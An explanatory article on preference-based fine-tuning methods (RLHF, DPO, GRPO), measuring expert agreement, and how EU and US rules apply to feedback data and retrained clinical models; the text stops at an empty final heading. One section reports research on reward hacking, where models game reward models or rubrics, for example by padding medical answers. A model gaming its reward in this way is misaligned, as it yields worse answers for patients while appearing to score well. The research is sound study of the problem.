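# Preference-based fine-tuning in medicine, finance and law

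## How preference-based fine-tuning works and how expert agreement is measured

Preference-based fine-tuning is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training, using judgments by people or other models about which of two or more answers to a question is better. The methods suit qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as tact, caution or a sensible order of priorities. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used them to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT was over a hundred times smaller. Developers have since applied the methods to medicine, finance and law, where judging answers well usually requires professional training and a bad answer can cause harm.

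### Sorting a doctor's inbox

Many patients in the United States write to their doctors through web portals, and clinics have to decide which messages to open first. Software can sort messages into categories such as "urgent" and "non-urgent", but clinicians' thresholds for urgency vary with their specialty, experience and location, and the messages within each category remain unranked. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) replaces the categories with the simpler question of which of two messages is more urgent. A program compares every pair of messages and ranks the inbox by how often each message is judged more urgent, which takes 435 comparisons for 30 messages.

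Triage nurses and physicians judged every pair in two inboxes of 30 invented messages. For two larger collections, one from a Reddit forum with verified clinicians and one from a US hospital, a language model used a clinician's reply to each message to place the message on a six-level scale, from emergency care down to no care needed. The gap between the two messages' levels determined each pair's label. Training on such pairs raised the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model from 66% to 85% on the Reddit messages and from 67% to 74% on the hospital's. On the pairs that clinicians had judged, the gain was smaller, from 68% to 71%. Part of the difference probably comes from the amount of training data, which was much larger for Reddit. But the Reddit and hospital scores also measure agreement with labels that a language model helped to make.

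Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on people's choices between answers. Suppose a patient asks whether to keep taking a blood pressure tablet that causes dizziness. Hundreds of different replies would be acceptable, so there is no single correct text to train on, but a physician who sees two drafts can quickly pick the safer one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert writes that a core intuition behind the approach is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He also notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

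### Supervised fine-tuning

Preference training usually begins with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example answers. SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The model's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to $y_t$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples, and all logarithms are natural. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the example answers.

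InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage used about 13,000 prompts. The weakness of SFT is that it treats every token of an example as correct and never shows the model what a bad answer looks like. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models can learn the structure of their examples without the factual accuracy or reasoning, and that a polished style makes users more likely to trust the result. In legal work, for example, a model could produce a properly formatted memo that cites the wrong statute.

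### From comparisons to a score

Comparisons become useful for training once there is a rule that connects them to numbers. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, or score, of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If the first answer has a reward of 2.0 and the second 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$, so judges should prefer the first answer about 73% of the time.

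The probability that one answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Preference comparisons therefore fix the scores for one question only up to an added constant, and comparing scores across questions means little. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on search results in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to a language model's comparisons of documents within each query. The correlation between a query's average score and its average grade from human annotators was 0.538, and it rose to 0.795 when they put all queries on one scale using five yes/no criteria for every document. A hospital or bank that wants to know whether an answer is good enough to send therefore needs an absolute standard as well as comparisons.

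A reward model is a language model that outputs one number instead of text. Its training data are preference pairs, each made of a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, and its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. With rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the first answer and 1.31 if the judge chose the second, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

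Ouyang and colleagues saved labor by asking each labeler to rank between four and nine answers at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Because those pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem. A count of preference pairs can therefore overstate how many separate judgments the experts made.

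### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that this model wrote the answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model has drifted from that copy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the model's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts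 $0.1 \times \log 10 \approx 0.23$ from the reward of an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start.

The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on judgments of a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range.

InstructGPT's developers carried out this step with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The training also lowered performance on several public language tests, and the team recovered much of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the updates. A developer who trains a clinical model on physicians' preferences has the same reason to check whether the training has reduced the model's knowledge.

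### Direct preference optimization

RLHF keeps several large models in play and generates text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective can do without a separate reward model. Their argument starts from the known solution of the RLHF objective for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

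The best model $\pi^*$ is the starting model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But the equation also works in the other direction, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

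The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\log Z(x)$, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is an answer's log-ratio, which measures how far its probability has moved since training began. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the difference inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$. Then $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69, so the model has made some progress on this pair.

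The DPO loss depends only on how far the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected answer's. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 therefore give the same loss as any other pair with a gap of 5. The loss falls as the gap widens, which can happen even while the chosen answer becomes less probable.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding single-turn dialogues. DPO also needs much less computing power, which explains its appeal to hospital and university teams with few graphics processors. However, it depends on a fixed set of preference pairs. Lambert stresses that preference data work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *FinRegQA-EU*, a study of questions on EU financial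 rules, that DPO learns little from a rejected answer that the model would never have written.

### Group relative policy optimization

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) returns to reinforcement learning but drops one of its expensive parts. PPO trains an extra model, often as large as the language model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, replaces the prediction with a comparison inside a group. The model writes $G$ answers to one prompt, a scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage

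$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then maximizes, in the whole-answer form that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives,

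$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)$ compares answer $i$'s present probability with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the model that wrote it. The clip function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. The last term is the drift penalty from RLHF. (Rakhmasari and colleagues use the same four letters for group robust preference optimization, a variant of DPO.)

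GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that every advantage is then zero, whether the model solved the problem every time or never. GRPO also needs many scores. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so one full pass would require over nine million scores. No panel of physicians could supply that many, so GRPO in professional domains always relies on an automatic scorer.

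*DeepSeekMath* also reports that reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer correct more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. The gain came from shifting probability toward answers that the model could already produce. If the same holds for a medical model, preference training will not fill gaps in its knowledge of drugs or diseases.

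### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A reward model is a stand-in for its judges, and a language model that trains against it long enough will find the places where the two come apart. The usual name for this is reward over-optimization, or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it with an artificial judge, a fixed "gold" reward model in the role of the human labelers. They trained other reward models on the gold model's verdicts, optimized against those, and watched the gold score. It rose at first, then fell, while the score in use for training kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the curve

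$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and all drift beyond that point makes the answers worse.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that leave out the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization with a reward model also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

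How much expert data does it take to push the peak outward? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement that $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$ can support:

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the spread in true quality among possible answers and $p$ is the share of them that is relevant to a given prompt. Experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted growth, even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. Because of the logarithm, paying experts for many more comparisons brings only a modest improvement. Under the simplest form of the law, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the attainable gain by about 15%. The law also implies that a small expert dataset supports only a little drift, so $\beta$ should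 be high or training short. The evidence is limited because a 70-billion-parameter model served as the judge, the noise was random rather than a bias that all judges share, and the experiments selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a model on them.

### Where the signal comes from

Direct comparisons by experts are the closest to the original idea and the most expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about half a million dollars over some six weeks, and that quality problems force buyers to discard much of the early data. Those figures are for preference data in general and include no premium for doctors or lawyers. Human judges also favor long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and agreement with their own views, without being asked to. The resulting model reflects the preferences of whoever did the judging. Ouyang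 and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and did not claim that it captured broader human values. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers from the training group 72.4% of the time and those of labelers outside it 69.6% of the time. The drop was small, but both groups worked from the same instructions.

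Experts can instead write rubrics, which are lists of checkable criteria for what a good answer contains or avoids. An expert writes the rubric for each question once, and a grader, usually a language model, can then apply it to any number of answers. The danger lies in what a rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with rubrics in which 90.2% of the criteria rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding something undesirable. A model can score well on such a rubric by saying more. The study found the same patterns, more weakly, on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, where 22.5% of the criteria concern things to avoid.

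An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, with or without written principles to guide it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known version with principles, people write the principles and a model judges the individual answers. The judgments then require only computing time, plus whatever it takes to check the judge against experts. Ziems and colleagues list questions this leaves open, including who agrees on the principles, how to revise them, and what happens when they are ambiguous. AI judges also have known biases toward the answer that comes first, longer answers and their own writing. Rakhmasari and colleagues report another bias that is serious for legal and financial work. Their judges treated a high density of citations as a sign of good grounding and failed to detect when the citations were fabricated.

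A verifiable reward comes from a fixed rule that compares the model's answer with a known correct one, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The correct answer might be a multiple-choice option, the result of a calculation or a list of the legal provisions that an official answer cites. Each check takes almost no effort, although someone has to produce the correct answers first. But a rule that checks only the cited provisions doesn't check the explanation, so a model can learn to cite the right provision and misstate its meaning. Much of the work of doctors and advisers also has no known correct answer to compare against.

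Projects often combine these sources. In the inbox study, clinicians wrote the replies, a language model turned the replies into levels, and a simple subtraction turned the levels into pairs.

### Measuring agreement between experts

If two physicians would label a pair of responses differently, its label depends partly on which of them judges it. Developers therefore have several people judge the same items and report how often they agree. Percent agreement is the share of items that receive the same verdict. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group whose judgments were not used in training agreed 77.3% of the time.

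Percentages flatter the raters when one verdict is common. Suppose two physicians each call 30 out of 100 answers undesirable, and agree on 74:

| | B: undesirable | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: undesirable** | 17 | 13 | 30 |
| **A: acceptable** | 13 | 57 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Had they handed out their verdicts at random in the same proportions, both would have said "undesirable" in $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of cases and "acceptable" in $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49\%$, for a chance agreement of 58%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

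$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.38$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The two physicians had a kappa of 0.38, and they agreed on only 17 of the 43 answers that at least one of them called undesirable.

Agreement percentages from different studies are not directly comparable because chance agreement depends on the task. When raters must choose between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%. If InstructGPT's labelers chose this way, their 72.6% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45, which is higher than the kappa for the 74% agreement in the table.

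Krippendorff's alpha does the same job from the side of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the table above, alpha is also about 0.38. Its advantage is that it accepts more than two raters, handles missing verdicts and can count a gap between grades 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's own cut-offs, which treat 0.80 and above as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative and anything lower as unreliable.

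Professionals often fall short of those thresholds. In *MedTutor* (2026), two board-certified radiologists rated teaching material produced by a language model. Their alpha was 0.661 for one model's textbook summaries, 0.493 for the relevance of research papers and 0.048, close to chance, for the quality of multiple-choice questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies, and their kappa ranged from 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user to 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. With 60 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.40 ran from 0.04 to 0.64, which shows how imprecise estimates from small validation samples can be. The AI judges in the same study reached 0.63 to 0.72 against the average of the two experts. An average contains less individual noise and is easier to match, so these figures don't show that the AI judges are better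 than the experts.

A low coefficient has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. The instructions may be vague, which was the explanation given in the radiologists' study for its coefficient of 0.048. The experts may hold different but defensible professional views, in which case forcing a consensus discards information. Or one verdict may be rare, which can lower the coefficient even when raters usually agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four datasets in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 despite raw agreement above 85%. Dangerous medical advice may also be rare, so a study of it should publish the full table of verdicts along with the coefficient. High agreement does not prove that the raters are right, since two physicians who learned the same outdated guideline can agree on a wrong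 answer.

### What a regulated setting adds

In a regulated field, the judgments have to come from a qualified source, and passing the screening test given to InstructGPT's contractors would not qualify anyone to assess a treatment plan. Developers may also have to record who judged what and under which instructions. Public examples are scarce. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all their human preference data together with the methods behind it. Privacy rules also restrict which data can be used for training. Gatto and colleagues had to process the hospital's messages on an offline machine with a single graphics processor, which was too small to train their 32-billion-parameter model, and they could not publish the messages afterwards. When a trained model gives a patient or client a wrong answer, some person or firm has to take responsibility.

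## What the law requires of feedback data and retrained models

Legislators and regulators wrote the rules on medical products, patient records and bank models with other kinds of software in mind, and the main provisions do not mention preference pairs or reward models. A developer therefore has to work out how rules about data sets, product changes and confidential records apply to a nurse's choice between two answers.

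In a hypothetical case, a software company sells emergency departments an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads a patient's description of their symptoms, suggests how soon a nurse should see them and gives its reasons, but the nurse decides. Every quarter, nurses at one hospital review 2,000 pairs of the assistant's answers to past patients and choose the answer they prefer in each pair. The company then trains the next version on their choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). The relevant rules differ in legal force and in how settled they are.

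| Rules | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding regulation | Amended in July 2026; duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US device law on decision-support software | Binding statute, with explanatory FDA guidance | FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 |
| US predetermined change control plans | Binding statute, with explanatory FDA guidance | Final guidance of December 2024, reissued in August 2025 |
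| US guidance on banks' model risk | Not enforceable | New text since April 2026, which excludes generative AI |
| HIPAA (US health privacy) and GDPR (EU data protection) | Binding | Both apply now |

### When a triage tool is high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act puts its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and a triage tool can enter that class by two routes. One is the list of uses in Annex III, where point 5(d), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a tool that puts emergency department patients in order without assessing them clinically is high-risk, and so is a chatbot that sorts messages to a mental health crisis service by severity. A tool that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is outside point 5(d), because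 it does not evaluate or classify the calls. Gatto and colleagues' inbox-ranking model for routine patient messages would probably be outside it too, since it handles no emergencies.

The other route to high-risk status is through product law. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. EU device rules require outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The example assistant interprets symptoms, so it is probably high-risk by this route.

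The route determines who checks the product. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of an Annex III triage tool assesses its own compliance without an outside body. A medical device goes through the device-law procedure, which normally involves a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has approved for the purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that a system on both routes follows the device procedure.

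The route also determines when the high-risk duties apply. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products. The amended article on dates has no rule for a system that falls under both routes, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier date.

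Some of these rules could still change. The European Commission released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) for comment in May 2026, ahead of a final version. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that, under the draft guidelines, one module with a high-risk use makes the whole system high-risk. A company that added triage to a general patient chatbot would therefore have to meet the high-risk duties for the entire chatbot. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it may reduce the AI Act's requirements in those areas.

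### Which clinical software the FDA regulates

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the assistant only if it is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must work with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references, and support the clinician's decision instead of driving it, according to the training provider CITI Program. Finally, the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's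 Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says this last criterion is meant to keep clinicians from relying primarily on the software for a diagnosis or treatment decision.

The assistant handles only text, so it meets the ban on images and signals. The requirement for independent review is harder to meet. The assistant gives reasons, but training has favored the reasons that nurses liked, and an explanation that reads well doesn't prove how the model reached its suggestion. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* also warns that time-critical use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight, and emergency triage is time-critical almost by definition. The assistant is therefore probably a device. A version that wrote directly to patients would almost certainly be one, since the exemption is for tools that clinicians use.

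The guidance has no special rule for language models. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented the January revisions as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the documents do not specifically mention it. They add that the agency issued the revisions without seeking public comment.

### Collecting the messages

Once the assistant is high-risk in the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act governs its data and Article 11 requires a technical file. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers' data management to cover where the data come from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. The technical file must describe the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained and selected them, according to the Commission's *Annex IV* page. A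 datasheet for each quarterly batch would meet both requirements by recording the dates and departments the messages came from, the rule for choosing them, the steps taken to remove names, and the legal basis for using them.

That last entry is the difficult one, because patients described their symptoms to get treatment, not to train software. With narrow exceptions, the AI Act leaves the reuse of those descriptions for training to data protection law.

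In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule lets a hospital use identifiable records without patients' authorization for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include assessing and improving quality. Having nurses compare a model's answers to improve their own hospital's triage plausibly counts as operations, provided they see no more of each record than they need. The company training the model must sign a business associate agreement with the hospital before it handles the records, and may use them only as the agreement and the rule allow. Training a product for sale to other hospitals is harder to describe as a service to the first one, so companies often prefer de-identified data, which HIPAA does not restrict. To de-identify records, the hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier or have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very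 small. Both methods are laborious for free text, because a patient may mention an employer or a rare illness mid-sentence.

The GDPR is stricter. Using health data requires both an ordinary legal basis and one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent, the provision of care, or research under a law with safeguards. The exception for care does not clearly cover training a commercial product. A company that works only on the hospital's instructions is a processor and needs a contract to that effect. If it trains a model for its own purposes, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis. Replacing names with codes improves security, but the messages remain personal data for a hospital that keeps the key. A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous either, according to a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which held that regulators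 should assess case by case whether anyone could extract the data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make AI training easier, so project teams should check the current wording before relying on these rules.

The American Bar Association's model rules, which states adapt into their own binding codes, forbid lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without informed consent, implied authority or a listed exception. Its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 advises lawyers to get informed consent before entering such information into a generative AI tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The duty also applies within a firm, because a model trained on one client's documents could reveal them to colleagues who represent other clients. A firm that asks its associates to compare drafts would therefore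 need to use invented cases or record the consent of each client whose case it uses.

All of these rules also apply when the rater is a machine. Sending a real message to another company's AI judge discloses it, just as showing it to a contractor does.

### Labelling the answers

Article 10 of the AI Act lists "annotation" and "labelling" among the operations that a provider must manage. Annex IV requires a description of labelling procedures and gives supervised learning as an example. Neither mentions comparisons, so applying them to the nurses' choices is an inference. It is a strong one, because the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and DPO uses preference pairs to do that.

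The inference is weaker for the tools used to train the model on the experts' choices. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the nurses' choices would train a reward model, which the company could argue is not part of the product it sells. But Annex IV also requires the file to state what the system "is designed to optimise for", which for a model trained this way is the reward model's score.

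| Kind of feedback | Provision | Named or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on training data | Article 10(2)(c); Annex IV, point 2(d) | Named |
| Preference pairs | The same provisions | Inferred from the definition of training data |
| Reward models, rubrics, instructions to AI judges | Annex IV, point 2(b), on what the system optimizes for | Inferred |
| Raters' qualifications and agreement | Article 10(2) and (3), on assumptions and errors | Inferred, with no minimum standard |

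Article 10 also requires providers to formulate assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". This matters more for comparisons than for most labels. A nurse may prefer one answer because its urgency level seems right, its explanation seems clearer, or it is shorter. If the instructions do not specify which of these counts, each pair measures an unknown mixture of the three, and the company cannot state its assumption truthfully. One remedy is to ask about urgency and wording in separate questions and store the answers separately.

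A useful labelling record would contain the version of the instructions, a code for each nurse with their qualification and experience, both answers and their order, the version of the model that generated them, and the nurse's choice. The company would also need to measure disagreement, because data sets must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Suppose two nurses independently judge 200 of the 2,000 pairs and agree on 160. Agreement is 80% and, with chance agreement at 50%, kappa is 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.71. Neither Article 10 nor Annex IV sets a minimum kappa, so the company has to choose its own threshold and justify it.

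The provider must also consider who made these judgments. Article 10 requires data to be sufficiently representative and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. Nurses in a crowded city hospital may learn to send mild cases home quickly, while staff at a rural hospital far from the nearest specialist may want to be more cautious. A company that sells the assistant to both hospitals needs raters from each, or evidence that the difference does not matter.

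### Training the next version

For the training itself, Annex IV requires documentation of the development steps, any use of pre-trained models from other companies, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and the computing resources used. In DPO, the design choices include the drift coefficient β and the rule for when to stop training. A configuration file stored with each model version, plus a page explaining the design choices, would cover most of this.

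The company also depends on whoever made the underlying language model. The Omnibus requires suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access that the provider of a high-risk system needs for compliance. Open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. A company that downloads an open language model to build a triage tool should therefore not assume that the license replaces the agreement.

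Providers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and take measures against them. Quarterly preference training creates such a loop, since the nurses compare answers that the previous version wrote. Suppose the assistant underrates heart attack symptoms that are more common in women. Both answers may then understate the urgency, and training would reward the less dangerous one even though it is wrong. The company therefore also needs cases with a known correct urgency level. It would document the check with a table of missed emergencies by sex, age group and language, for both the old and new versions.

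Some checks for bias need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that a hospital would not otherwise give to a supplier. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, permits the use of such data in exceptional cases. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate, pseudonymise the records, control and document access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must also record why the processing was strictly necessary. The article covers only bias detection and correction, so it does not give the company general permission to train on patients' messages. Its ban on passing the data to other parties would also make it hard to use outside labelling contractors.

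### Releasing an update in the EU

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". The AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If every update counted, a provider that updates its model quarterly would need four assessments a year.

Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file are not substantial modifications. It is unclear whether this exception covers the assistant, because Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas the company's engineers start each round of training, test the result and decide whether to release it. The definition of a substantial modification offers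 a firmer basis for exempting planned retraining, because it excludes any change that the provider planned in the first assessment, whether or not the system learns automatically. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research center CERRE, likewise treats anticipated changes and continuous learning as separate grounds.

CERRE discusses two similar cases. In the first, a retailer periodically retrains a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE treats this as a gray area. In the second, the supplier of a tool that estimates surgical risk recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, following a change plan declared beforehand. CERRE concludes that this is probably not a substantial modification. The difference suggests that having a plan in advance matters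 more than the size of the change.

In the surgical case, two other systems use the risk score as an input. One advises on anaesthetic doses and the other monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. After the update, the same score refers to a different range of patients, so the ward system may perform worse even though it has not changed. Similarly, if the assistant's urgency levels feed into software that allocates beds, the company should test the assistant and that software together and tell the hospital what has changed.

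CERRE also observes that providers can choose how much to include in the first assessment. A broad plan reduces the need for later assessments but requires more evidence at the start. A plan for quarterly retraining, for instance, would not cover replacing the underlying language model, which would change the system far more than training on another 2,000 comparisons.

If the hospital did the training itself and substantially modified the system, it would become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the company would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The maker of a general chatbot can avoid this obligation by stating clearly that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

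A high-risk system released before the starting date for its route comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining counts as a change in design, so a company that relied on this exemption while releasing a new model every quarter would be taking a legal risk.

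### Change control plans in the United States

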